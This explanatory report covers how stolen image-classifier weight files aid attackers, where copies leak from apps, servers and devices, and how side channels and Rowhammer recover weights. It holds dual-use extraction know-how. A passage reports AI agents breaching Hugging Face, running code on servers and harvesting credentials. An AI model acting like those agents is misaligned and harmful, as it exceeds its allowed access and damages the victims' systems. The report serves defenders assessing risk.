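# Theft of an Image Classifier's Weight File: What an Attacker Gains and How to Limit the Loss

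## What a classifier's weight file contains and what white-box access means

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. It might distinguish cats from trucks, sound parts from cracked ones, or an employee's face from a stranger's. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which calculate the label using numbers that a computer has tuned on example pictures. The weight file stores those numbers and, usually, a description of the calculations. A thief who copies it has the main part of the classifier, while the owner's copy keeps working. How much the thief gains over an ordinary customer depends on what the file contains and what the customer could already see.

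### From pixels to a label

PyTorch's *Training a Classifier* (2017), a tutorial for a widely used toolkit, builds a small but complete classifier for colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one of ten things, such as a plane, a cat or a ship. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture is 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers. Code outside the network first rescales these numbers to lie between −1 and 1.

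Two convolution layers first slide five-by-five-pixel filters across the picture and compute how strongly each patch matches each filter. The first layer has six filters and the second has sixteen. After each of these layers, the network sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which leaves 400 numbers after the second layer. Three more layers compute weighted sums of all the values in the layer before, reducing the 400 numbers to 120, then 84, then ten class scores. The program picks the class with the highest score and looks up its name. Other classifiers compare a score with a threshold. For example, a face-login system might accept a user only when the score for the right person exceeds 0.9.

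A classifier's architecture is the arrangement of its layers, including their types, sizes and order. Its parameters are the tuned numbers: weights, which multiply values, and biases, which the network adds afterwards. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) lists this network's layer sizes, which give a total of 62,006 parameters. Commercial classifiers often have millions of parameters, but they have the same kinds of parts.

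### One gradient for training, another for attack

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and that measure is the loss. The tutorial uses cross-entropy. The ten scores become ten probabilities that add up to one, and the loss for a picture is

L = −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that spreads its bets evenly over ten classes has p = 0.1 and a loss of about 2.30. In the tutorial's run the average loss was 2.17 over the first 2,000 steps and 1.31 over the last 2,000 reported.

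What brings the loss down is the gradient, the list of rates at which an output or error changes as each input value or parameter changes. During training the software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, which is 0.001 in the tutorial. The tutorial also adds part of the previous steps to each new one. These steps change the weights while the pictures stay fixed.

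An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same calculus to compute ∂L/∂x, which measures how the loss changes with each of the 3,072 pixel values x. The attacker then nudges the pixels to raise the loss. The result is an adversarial example, an image altered slightly and on purpose so that the classifier mislabels it.

A single weighted sum shows why an attacker needs the weight file to calculate exactly how changing each pixel affects a score. If the score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its rate of change with respect to the weight w₁ is the pixel value x₁, and its rate of change with respect to the pixel x₁ is the weight w₁. A customer who submits a picture knows the pixel values but not the weights, which determine which pixels are worth changing. A real network chains many such sums, so calculating the exact gradient with respect to the image requires the parameters of every layer.

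### What the file holds, and what it often leaves out

File formats differ in how much of the network they record. The file that PyTorch recommends for saving, a "state dict", pairs each layer's name with its parameters but doesn't contain the architecture. Inkawhich explains that the programmer has to supply the code that defines the layers. The names and sizes still reveal a good deal about those layers. For example, an entry named "conv1.weight" with dimensions 6 × 3 × 5 × 5 almost certainly holds six five-by-five filters over three colour channels. Training checkpoints, which developers save so that they can resume an interrupted run, contain the same parameters plus the internal state of the training procedure, and often the latest loss. Inkawhich puts them at two to three times the size of the model alone. Because a checkpoint includes all the model's parameters, leaking one is at least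 as serious for the owner as leaking the release file.

Deployment formats are usually more complete, because the software that runs them has no other description of the model. ONNX, an open format for moving models between toolkits, requires a graph of the operations and the names, types and shapes of the inputs and outputs. The graph also holds the parameters, and ordinary viewing tools can display all of it. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* that LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), Google's format for phones and other small devices, also stores both structure and weights. The LiteRT runtime does not provide gradients, but a model can often be converted to a format that supports them.

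Much of the information needed to use a classifier can be stored outside the weight file, and the most important example is how to preprocess images. A network trained on pixel values between −1 and 1 gives poor answers if it receives values between 0 and 255, and one trained on images in red-green-blue order needs its input in that order. ONNX's *Metadata* defines fields for recording such choices, but describes them as experimental and only recommends filling them in. According to Google's *Adding metadata to LiteRT models*, the model's creator supplies the normalization values, and Google's tools accept a model with no metadata.

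The names of the labels may be missing too. The network outputs a row of numbers, and the list that matches the fourth number to "cat" can be stored in a separate text file. In the PyTorch tutorial, the rescaling and the ten names are in the script, not the saved file. The surrounding application normally contains the decision thresholds and rules such as sending doubtful pictures to a human reviewer.

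These gaps probably slow a thief only slightly in most cases. For ordinary three-channel colour images, the ONNX fields allow two channel orders, two brightness curves and four pixel ranges, which makes sixteen combinations. Someone with a few dozen pictures of known content could try them all and use the same pictures to work out which output position belongs to which label. Unusual normalization values or a specialised set of labels would take more work. *Beyond the Model* (2023), a study of Android apps, notes that the code that loads the model also leads to its preprocessing and postprocessing, so a thief who took the file from a phone app may not have to guess at all. But neither the file nor the app contains thresholds and rules that stay on the owner's server.

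### Quantization is compression

The numbers in a deployed file often look nothing like the ones that training produced. Training commonly uses 32-bit numbers with a fractional part. Quantization replaces them with low-precision integers, together with a scale and an offset (the "zero point") for turning the integers back. The rule in ONNX's *QuantizeLinear* amounts to

q = round(w / scale) + offset,

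with any result outside the integer type's range cut off at the limit, which for signed 8-bit integers means −128 or 127.

Take a weight w = 0.374, a scale of 0.01 and an offset of 3. Dividing gives 37.4, which rounds to 37, and adding the offset gives 40. The file stores 40. To read it back, the software applies the reverse rule from Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*:

w′ = (q − offset) × scale = (40 − 3) × 0.01 = 0.37

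The round trip has cost 0.004. No weight within the range can lose more than half the scale, here 0.005. (LiteRT's current specification fixes the offset for weights at zero and keeps non-zero offsets for the values that flow between layers, so a LiteRT file would store 37 in this case. It reads back as 0.37 all the same.)

Quantization to one-byte weights would shrink the tutorial network's parameters from about 248 kilobytes to about 63, but it would not keep them secret. The formula is public and has no key, and the LiteRT converter writes the scale and offset into the same file because the device needs them to run the model. The rounding does not protect the owner either, because the deployed classifier itself uses the rounded value, 0.37. The thief therefore has exactly the model in service and lacks only the extra digits of the trained version.

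### Three levels of access

Security researchers usually sort attackers into three levels, shown in the table, by how much they know about the model. The API in the first row is the interface through which users send images to a hosted classifier and receive labels or scores.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What stays hidden | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The images they submit and the labels or scores that come back | Architecture, parameters, internal values, exact gradients | A customer of the API |
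| Grey-box | Outputs plus part of the model: its architecture, some layers, or the public model from which the owner fine-tuned it | The remaining parameters | A partly encrypted file, or a known public starting model |
| White-box | The architecture and every parameter, and so any internal value or gradient | The training images, and whatever the owner keeps outside the file | A complete, readable weight file |

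Fine-tuning a model means taking one that someone else has already trained, often a free download, and training it further on your own pictures. An attacker who recognises the starting model knows much about the fine-tuned model before stealing anything.

Studies define white-box access differently, so an assessor who compares them should check each one's definition. The table's white-box row follows Zhou and colleagues, who require full access to the model's structure and parameters. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also requires access to the training data, so it classes a thief who has the whole model but none of its training pictures as a grey-box attacker. Atrey, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Preserving Server-Side Privacy of On-Device Models*, require less, and call a model white-box when users can see its inputs and outputs but not what it has learned internally.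 Under the table's definition, a bare PyTorch state dict, which contains every parameter, gives white-box access only once the thief has worked out the architecture.

### On a server or on the user's device

Which row describes an ordinary user depends on where the classifier runs. If it runs on a server, the weight file stays on machines the owner controls, and users get black-box access through the API. The owner can log and limit their queries and close accounts. If it runs on a phone, camera or car, the file ships with the product, so every customer has a copy in some form.

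Owners have good reasons to accept this. Atrey and colleagues list faster responses, user data that never leaves the device, operation without a connection and lower computing bills. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) add in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* that regulation in healthcare and finance typically limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. They also list less exposure to network attacks as a benefit, whereas Atrey and colleagues warn that a model on the device lies outside the cloud's security perimeter. The two claims are compatible, because the first mainly concerns the user's data and the second the owner's model. A device that works offline also lets its holder run any number of queries that the model's owner never sees, even if the file stays encrypted.

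Encryption or secure hardware can limit a device's user to black-box or grey-box access. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *SoK*, a survey of model theft from devices, where a partial or reconstructed model gives grey-box information and an unencrypted one gives white-box information.

### Four losses to assess

A thief who has the file can run the classifier on their own machine with no fee, query limit or terms of service, perhaps for a purpose the owner would have refused.

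The image gradient makes evasion easier. In evasion, an attacker prepares pictures, or objects to place in front of a camera, that the owner's classifier will misclassify. Nayan and colleagues give the example of face authentication, where a leaked model could help attackers get past a security check. Evasion harms the running service for as long as it uses the stolen model or a closely related one.

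A weight file can also expose private training data, because the parameters are computed from the training images and can retain traces of them. An attacker might use membership inference to determine whether a given image was in the training set. If the classifier was trained on one clinic's scans, this may reveal that a person was a patient. NIST also lists reconstruction, in which the attacker infers the content of the training data.

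The last loss is competitive value. According to Nayan and colleagues, a leaked model gives away research and development that the owner paid for, and may help a rival.

Copying the weight file does not disrupt the service, because the original keeps working. NIST describes energy-latency attacks, which increase a model's running time and power use, as needing only black-box access. A copy alone also does not let the thief tamper with the owner's model, because tampering requires control of that model's parameters or training data.

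Research has not covered these losses evenly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works on models that run on devices and found that half of the proposed defences dealt with theft of intellectual property, while only about a quarter of the attack papers did. Roughly a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but no defence paper in the review addressed them. An owner will find more published help for preventing theft of the file than for dealing with evasion after it has been stolen.

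How much each loss matters also varies greatly between classifiers. Theft of the tutorial network would harm nobody, since its code and training pictures are public. For a face-login system, the main worries would be evasion and the privacy of the people in the training set. For a defect detector trained on ten years of a factory's own labelled photographs, the main worry would more likely be that a competitor no longer needs to collect such photographs.

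## Finding every place from which the file can be taken

A deployed classifier usually exists in several copies. Training leaves checkpoints behind, engineers convert the finished network for each kind of device, and every phone that installs the app may receive another copy. A thief needs only one copy and will probably take the least guarded. The assessor therefore has to list all the copies before judging how well each is protected.

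### Following the file from training to the user

A practical way to list these places is to follow the file from training onward and ask, for each copy, who can read it and what traces a theft would leave. The table gives typical answers for a company that trains its own classifier and ships it in a phone app. The model registry in the second row is the catalogue from which the company's teams fetch finished models.

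| Where the copy sits | Who can usually read it | What a theft would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Training storage | The machine-learning team, storage administrators, any program running under their accounts | Access logs, if the owner records reads |
| Model registry | Everyone with an account in the project, and automated jobs | A download record tied to an account |
| Build system | Release engineers, build scripts and the outside software those scripts load | Build logs, perhaps an unexplained outgoing transfer |
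| App package | Anyone who can download the app | One more download in the store's count |
| Device storage | The device's holder, sometimes only after bypassing the operating system's restrictions | Nothing the owner can see |
| Device memory | The device's holder, while the model is loaded | Usually nothing, unless the app detects and reports tampering |
| Backups | Backup administrators and the storage company | Restore logs, which may expire before the backup does |
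| Contractors | The contractor's staff, and whoever gets into its systems | Records that the owner can see only if the contract allows it |

Copying a file doesn't change it, so on the owner's systems the main evidence of a theft is a record that somebody read the file. Some cloud storage services log reads of individual files only if the customer turns on that logging, so a company that has never checked may discover after a leak that it has no such records. For copies on users' devices, the owner normally has no log of reads.

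Exact duplicates are easy to find with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. But changing a single byte gives a different hash, so the search misses every quantized, converted or encrypted version, and the training checkpoints. The assessor has to find those by searching by file type and size, and by asking the engineers which versions they have stored.

Old releases belong on the list too, because removing a model from the current release leaves earlier copies in circulation. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) took a census of the models that Apple builds into its operating systems. They found five models with unencrypted weights in the system image for iOS 12.5.8, made for old iPhones, including a wrist-detection model that Apple has since retired.

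### Four routes to a model on a device

Nayan and colleagues group attacks that steal on-device models into four types. App-based attacks take the file from the app package, and device-based attacks read it from memory while the app runs. Communication-based attacks reconstruct the model from data moving between hardware components, or from sources such as power use, electromagnetic emissions and deliberately caused memory faults. Model-based attacks train an imitation on the model's outputs.

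A thief can get the owner's file most directly by unpacking the app's package or by reading the model from memory. Unpacking takes much less effort, because a program can unpack thousands of apps unattended, whereas reading a model from memory usually means getting one particular app to run its classifier.

### What app packages contain

An Android app package is a compressed archive that ordinary software can open. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) found most of the models it examined in two of the package's folders, "assets" and "res/raw", and checked each candidate file by trying to load it. Owners should do the same with their own releases, because the check takes minutes and the result is hard to dispute.

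*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known measurement of this exposure, though it is now old. It covered 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores. The study's program unpacked each app, searched its compiled libraries for the names of machine-learning frameworks, and picked out likely model files by name, folder and size. It found models in 1,468 apps, about 3% of the collection. That is probably an undercount, since the program missed 30 of 219 known machine-learning apps in a check.

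To separate encrypted models from readable ones, the program measured each file's entropy, which is a measure of how evenly its byte values are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i. A byte has 256 possible values, and if all are equally common, H reaches its maximum of 8. Good encryption produces bytes that look random, so encrypted files come very close to 8, while the readable model files mostly fell between 3.5 and 7.5. Compression also raises entropy, so the researchers ruled out compressed files separately and set the threshold for encryption at 7.99.

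By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps, or 41%, did not protect their models at all. This figure mostly reflects the Chinese stores, which supplied 1,290 of the apps. About three quarters of the Google Play apps with models left them unprotected; only 26% protected them, against 66% at the larger Chinese store. Counting models instead of apps also gives a higher figure, because one app may contain several. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 were readable, which is 65%, although Sun and colleagues print 77%.

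Nayan and colleagues later ran the same program on about 210,000 packages dating from 2020 onwards. It found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. The researchers could take 48.81% of all the models straight from the packages, but only 33.83% of the distinct ones, because unprotected models tended to recur in more apps than protected ones. These percentages are shares of models, so they can't be compared with the earlier study's 41%, which is a share of apps. Even the 65% comes from a different mix of stores, so the drop to 49% is weak evidence of improvement. Nayan and colleagues report that the success rate kept rising within their own collection.

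Many developers leave the file readable, even though decrypting a protected one takes little time. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds. They suspect that developers leave files unprotected because the available tools mostly work with only one vendor's products or one framework. Ignorance is another reason. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models had leaked, and five replied. One had not known that its models could be taken, and two others said they had no practical way to protect them.

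Readable model files are still common in 2026, even at Apple, which has ample security staff. Agyemang and colleagues examined 1,137 model files and bundles, mostly from system images that Apple distributes publicly, and found readable parameters in 368 (32%). The count includes repeat copies for different devices, and many of the models sort messages or predict battery charging instead of classifying pictures. The automatic test was weak for 43 of the 281 blocks of weights behind the result, because every value it sampled was the same. The remaining 68% of files and bundles were not necessarily encrypted. The researchers recognised no encryption in any of the storage formats, and they read many of the other weight blocks with purpose-built software. Apple may not regard these models as secrets, but an owner who wants to keep a model secret should not assume that the platform hides it.

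The same census gives a reason to list settings files as well as the weight file. The researchers found a settings file beside one text-message filter, and it contained the filter's decision threshold, 0.85. A classifier that works offline needs its threshold on the device, so a thief may take both files at once.

### Why encryption at rest leaves a gap

Encryption at rest means storing the file in scrambled form and unscrambling it with a key when the program needs it. This protects the file on a lost laptop or stolen backup disk if the key was stored somewhere else. It also stops a thief who only unpacks the app.

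Encryption protects the weight file only until the classifier runs. Ordinary software cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the app has to obtain the key, decrypt the file and place the weights in memory. The owner controls that memory on a server, but on a phone, whoever holds the device can wait for the app to decrypt the weights and then copy them without breaking the cipher. Hardware isolation can block access to the memory. Some methods compute directly on encrypted numbers, but Nayan and colleagues consider them far from practical because of the overhead.

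Sun and colleagues tested how often this gap matters. They chose 82 apps that appeared to have encrypted models, 23 at random from the 47 on Google Play and 59 from the Chinese stores for popularity and variety. They installed the apps on their own phones and watched the apps' memory with off-the-shelf software, allowing about two hours for each. They got the machine-learning function to run in 29 apps and recovered a model from 18 of those.

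The researchers report this as 66%, but 18 of 29 is 62%. The choice of denominator matters more than this error. The 62% is the success rate once the model was running, so it measures how well encryption protected the models. Dividing by all 82 apps gives 22%, the chance that a fairly unskilled outsider with two hours per app ended up with a model. Many of the other 53 apps were excluded only because they required a phone number from a particular region or a local bank account, which the researchers lacked but a local thief might well have.

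Neither percentage applies to all 866 apps with protected models, because the researchers picked most of their sample for popularity. Later papers tend to overlook this limit. *NeuroDeX* (2025), for example, repeats the 66% as if it covered protected apps in general.

Extra layers of encryption did not help much. One loan app encrypted each model separately, then encrypted them again as a package, and the researchers still found the decrypted models in memory. Of the 15 extracted models they describe individually, they captured 12 when the app freed its memory. Those apps had not erased the decrypted weights after using them.

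When Nayan and colleagues tried to repeat the memory attack, they did much worse. Their large collection contained only 27 distinct encrypted models in formats that the tool could handle. They picked ten at random and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the monitoring software or never ran their models, and others required foreign phone numbers or bank accounts. The tool also recognises models by markers typical of particular frameworks, so it becomes less effective as new frameworks appear. An attacker who uses an old tool with little effort may therefore fail, but the decrypted weights could still be in memory. *THEMIS* (2025), a study of ways to mark on-device models, relied on the same kind of memory capture to obtain encrypted models.

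The inventory should also include keys and licences. Developers who buy a ready-made classifier often receive it encrypted, with a licence file that the software checks before decrypting the model. Sun and colleagues found such licences stored unprotected in app packages. They counted 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one that 12 companies shared. If a licence requires online activation, the supplier can count the devices and may notice that there are too many. The supplier has no control over how many devices use a model with an offline licence.

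### Leaks through somebody else's app

When a company licenses its classifier, each customer becomes another place from which the file can be taken. In the data of Sun and colleagues, only 22% of the protected models were unique to one app. The most widely shared model, a liveness detector that checks that the camera sees a living person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. The models recovered in the runtime test affected 347 apps, 40% of all those with protected models (the paper gives 43%). The researchers attacked only some of these apps and found the same models under the same protection in the rest, so extracting a model once was enough for every app that shared it.

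For a supplier, this means that the file's safety depends largely on the customer whose app is most accessible. For a buyer, the risk is that another customer's app exposes the same model. A bank may carefully lock down its own app while a photo-filter app with the same face model lets anyone reach the model without opening an account. The bank would have no sign that anything had happened. An assessor working for a buyer should therefore ask the supplier whether the model is exclusive and, if it isn't, who else ships it.

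### Web pages and small devices

A visitor's browser must download a classifier before running it inside a web page. The visit looks the same in the owner's server records whether the visitor only uses the classifier or also keeps the file. Scrambling the page's code makes theft harder, but the browser still receives the file and the owner still can't detect the copying from those records. Sun and colleagues found an app that ran its text-recognition model in a built-in browser window, with both the model and the code encrypted, and they still recovered the weights from memory.

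Cameras, sensors and appliances often run small classifiers on microcontrollers, which are single chips with very little memory. A thief can buy one of these products and try to read the chip directly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise a 2024 security survey of such devices by Huckelberry and colleagues, which lists memory extraction among the hardware attacks. The survey found the stronger countermeasures too demanding for these chips, but settings that block outside reading of the stored contents remain workable. The factory may forget to switch these settings on, so the assessor should check units from the production line as well as the design documents. Whoever programs the chips at the factory probably has the readable file too, so the manufacturer belongs in the contractor row of the table.

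### Servers, registries and people

If a classifier runs only on the owner's servers, its weight file can't be stolen from users' devices. A thief has to break into the company's systems or get help from an insider, but a single success may give access to every model the company has and the training pictures.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other organisations, shows how such a break-in can proceed. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset made a data-processing machine run the intruder's code. From there the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was a swarm of AI agents belonging to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and took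 full control of at least one.

These accounts do not list any model weights among what the agents took. Hugging Face named internal datasets and service credentials in its first notice, and Axios adds four private code repositories. Hugging Face also found no evidence of tampering with public models, but that would not rule out copying. A risk assessment can cite the case as evidence that an intruder can get close to stored models, but not as an example of weight theft.

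It also shows how much evidence an investigation may need. According to a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions over four and a half days. To do so, the company matched its own platform records with logs that the agents had left in a code sandbox. Most victims will not have such logs. Even with them, Hugging Face later edited its account to correct the campaign's duration and the description of the datasets, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes. An owner whose hosting company reports a breach should treat the first list of losses as provisional, and should not wait for the final one before replacing any credentials that could open the model store.

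In another documented case, a researcher gained access to a company's private models without breaking in. *Organization confusion on Hugging Face* describes how the researcher registered an organisation account under the company's name. Employees mistook it for the real one, joined it and uploaded models, which the researcher could then read. The case study calls them only "private models", so they may not have included an image classifier. The company's own registry would have recorded nothing unusual, because the employees were authorised to handle the files. An assessor can look for such accounts by searching public hosting sites for the company's name and asking who controls each one.

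A deliberate insider is harder to spot because taking the file may look like ordinary work. The log entry is the same whether an engineer downloads the classifier to test it or to sell it. The entry is useful only if it identifies a person, and many build systems fetch models through an account shared by a whole team. Contractors may also keep copies after the job ends. If an outside firm converted the classifier for a new camera chip two years ago, the assessor should find out whether anyone asked the firm to delete the file afterwards and whether it did.

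## Judging whether weights can be recovered from physical signals

An attacker can sometimes work out the weights even if the owner has secured every copy on the list and nobody can read the weight file or the memory that holds it. The device's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes, including the weights, and the attacker measures these variations. Researchers call this a side-channel attack and first used it in the 1990s to recover secret keys from devices such as smart cards.

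Attackers in laboratories have recovered single weights and whole first layers from physical signals. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) write in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that they know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from a device such as a camera or drone. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, however, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) credit one attack, NNLeak, with extracting full models from AI accelerators. Both statements can be true if NNLeak's targets were shallow networks.

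### From a power reading to a weight

A trace is a recording of a device's power use or electromagnetic emission during one run of the network. The attacker records many traces with different known inputs, then tests guesses for one weight at a time. To test a guess, the attacker must predict the signal it would produce. The simplest prediction uses the Hamming weight, the number of ones in a value's binary form, because a chip's power use often rises or falls with that number.

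Suppose a weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker has recorded the device's power use as it multiplied the weight by 1, 3 and 5. The readings in this example are invented.

| Input | If the weight is 3 | Ones | If the weight is 5 | Ones | Power reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 = 0011 | 2 | 5 = 0101 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 9 = 1001 | 2 | 15 = 1111 | 4 | 19 |
| 5 | 15 = 1111 | 4 | 25 = 11001 | 3 | 41 |

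The readings follow the predictions for 3. Correlation analysis expresses the match as a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means predictions and readings rise and fall exactly in step. The correlation is 0.997 for a weight of 3 and −0.08 for a weight of 5, so the attacker picks 3. Real readings contain noise, so a wrong guess can match by chance unless the attacker collects many more traces. Some guesses are also hard to tell apart. A weight of 6 would have scored the same as 3, because doubling a binary number shifts its ones without changing how many there are.

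The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change when a new value overwrites an old one. If 15 (1111) replaces 9 (1001), the two middle bits change and the distance is 2. This often suits neural networks better, because a chip typically computes a weighted sum by adding one product at a time to a running total:

new total = old total + w · x

To test a guess for the weight w, the attacker has to know the old total and the input x. In the first layer, x comes from the picture. In later layers, x is the output of earlier layers, which the attacker has to calculate with the weights recovered so far. The attacker therefore has to recover the weights one at a time, layer by layer, and needs to know the architecture in advance.

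### Perfect measurements are not enough for a deep network

Qaiss and colleagues examined how hard it would be to recover weights with perfect equipment. They simulated the traces, so each one contained the exact Hamming weights or distances and no noise. They attacked trained classifiers that sort small pictures into ten classes and have 16-bit floating-point weights. For comparison, they simulated the same attack on AES, a standard cipher, and recovered its full key with fewer than ten traces.

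Making a copy that classifies as accurately as the original took 5,000 traces with Hamming distances, or 20,000 with Hamming weights, for a network with eight layers. For VGG-11, an older classifier design with 11 layers, it took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the researchers' count, 200,000 traces were not enough, and that one attempt used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, worth over $5,000. Even for the eight-layer network, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

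Depth seems to matter more than size, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights (9.7 and 11 million). Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of layers. Three networks are weak evidence for this, but the layers of VGG-11 show the same trend. The second took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

Rounding is one cause. A 16-bit floating-point number holds only about three decimal digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Between 8 and 16, the possible values are about 0.008 apart. If the running total is 8 and two neighbouring guesses for the weight give products of 0.3000 and 0.3003, both totals round to 8.297 and produce the same signal. The attacker has to find an input for which they round differently. In the simulation, neighbouring guesses gave the same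 total for about half of the inputs at a filter's second weight and for nearly all inputs at its last weights.

Data also become less varied in deeper layers. Unlike a cipher, which scrambles its input, a classifier discards detail until little more than the label remains. Deep layers therefore receive few distinct values and many zeros, and a weight that always multiplies zero has no effect on the signal. Attackers can partly compensate by using real pictures, which preserved more variety than random pixels did. They can also choose where in the picture to observe a filter, since the network applies each filter at many positions, and use the position with the most varied inputs. At 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 succeeded with this choice of position and failed without it.

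Noise makes recovering weights much harder. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise in the same units as the bit counts, which run from 0 to 16. At a noise level of 16, even 800,000 traces did not yield a working copy of the eight-layer network. They estimated the noise level in real measurements at 850. At that level, they used 12.24 million traces against a trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact classifier, and recovered exactly 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second's. Recovering the first layer alone would therefore take well over ten million traces.

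The estimate of 850 traces comes from a simulation adjusted to match the success rate of one earlier experiment, so it describes one measuring set-up. Better equipment or better predictions would lower that number.

### What attackers have recovered from real chips

That earlier experiment, *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023), was the first to extract weights from a GPU. Three of its researchers later worked on the simulation, so the sceptical study partly reassesses their own method. The *BarraCUDA* team used Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. They removed the heatsink, placed an electromagnetic probe beside the chip and practised on an identical board. On the older board, they spent ten days collecting traces, and recovering a weight took up to 20 million traces and about six minutes of computing. At that rate, recovering the 11 million weights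 of ResNet-18 would occupy one GPU for about 125 years, although many GPUs could share the work.

The attack on an EfficientNet extracted weights from the first two layers, but the network was untrained and its weights were random, which probably made the attack look easier than it is. In the later simulation, with noise and the number of traces held constant, the attacker recovered 86% of the first layer when the weights were random and they knew all the preceding values, compared with 34% for the trained network without that knowledge.

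Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) improved the method considerably in *Kraken*. They held a probe over the bare chip of a Jetson board and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and the best case took just over 10,000. Much of the gain came from better predictions. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and for each group the researchers added up the expected signals of the threads that used the same weight. They also set three of every four input values to zero so that only one weight affected each result.

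This matters for the many classifiers quantized to 8-bit integers, as in *Kraken*. Each weight then has at most 256 possible values instead of about 35,000, and integer totals don't lose small differences to rounding. Qaiss and colleagues left integer networks to future work, so the owner of a quantized classifier should not rely on the ten-million-trace figure. Depth probably still protects most of the network, since an attacker can't simply set a deep layer's inputs to zero. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues describe extracting a full model as a remaining challenge.

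The researchers also tried to recover weights using an antenna one metre from a desktop graphics card, with glass in between. The card was running a language model, and they attacked one weight in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew the seven weights before each one. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first for one of the three weights. They say the attack is not yet practical.

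Simpler chips give much clearer signals. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recovered an exact 32-bit weight from the power use of an Arm Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller. They first recorded 50,000 traces while running weights they had chosen, to learn what signal each Hamming weight (the number of 1 bits in a value) produced. They could then recover the target weight from 171 traces in 99% of trials, and from 263 or more in every trial. But they attacked only the first of the network's 67 weights and have not yet tested deeper layers. They also practised on the same board they attacked, and their own firmware signalled when the calculation began.

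### Reading weights through memory faults

An attacker who can run a program on the same machine may not need a probe. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the next row, an effect called Rowhammer. In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues used it to read data. A weak memory cell tends to flip when the cells directly above and below it hold the opposite value. The attacker's program keeps its own data in the weak cell, arranges for the victim's weights to occupy a neighbouring row, and infers the victim's bit from whether its own bit flips.

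The researchers used a desktop computer with older DDR3 memory. Their program had no special privileges, but they assumed the attacker knew the model's architecture. Over 10 to 12 days, they recovered about 90% of the top bits of an 8-bit ResNet-18's weights, and between 55% and 63% of the weights in full. They expected an attack on newer DDR4 memory to take about as long but did not test it.

Later work showed that GPU memory is vulnerable too. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card, and ruined the accuracy of models stored there, but they did not read any weights. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of card and flipped bits in the tables that determine which memory each program can reach. An ordinary program could then read all of the GPU's memory, including a language model's weights.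 This is more serious than *DeepSteal* because the attacker reads the actual weights and does not have to estimate any that are missing.

### Why part of a network can be enough

An attacker who wants a working classifier doesn't need every digit of each weight. The rounding that prevents an attacker from recovering a weight exactly also makes small errors harmless, because two guesses that give the same total usually lead to the same label. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, the error disappeared from the running total within a few additions in over 80% of cases. Their approximate copy of the eight-layer network, made from 5,000 noise-free traces, was about as useful for preparing adversarial examples as the original weights.

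Recovering only the early layers also helps an attacker, who can tell where recovery fails because the best guess no longer stands out from the rest. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers before that point and trained the remaining ones on labelled pictures. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Their adversarial examples also transferred to the original more often, though the advantage over an ordinary surrogate model shrank as they had to train more layers. However, they recovered the layers from noise-free traces. At the estimated real noise level, an attacker would have barely one correct layer to keep.

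*DeepSteal* provides evidence from real hardware. Rakin and colleagues trained a substitute using only the recovered top bits, which show whether a weight is positive or negative, and less than a tenth of the training data. Its accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 93.2% for the original and 73.2% for a substitute based on the architecture alone. Adversarial examples made on the first substitute cut the original's accuracy to 1.6%, while those made on the architecture-only substitute cut it to 61.3%.

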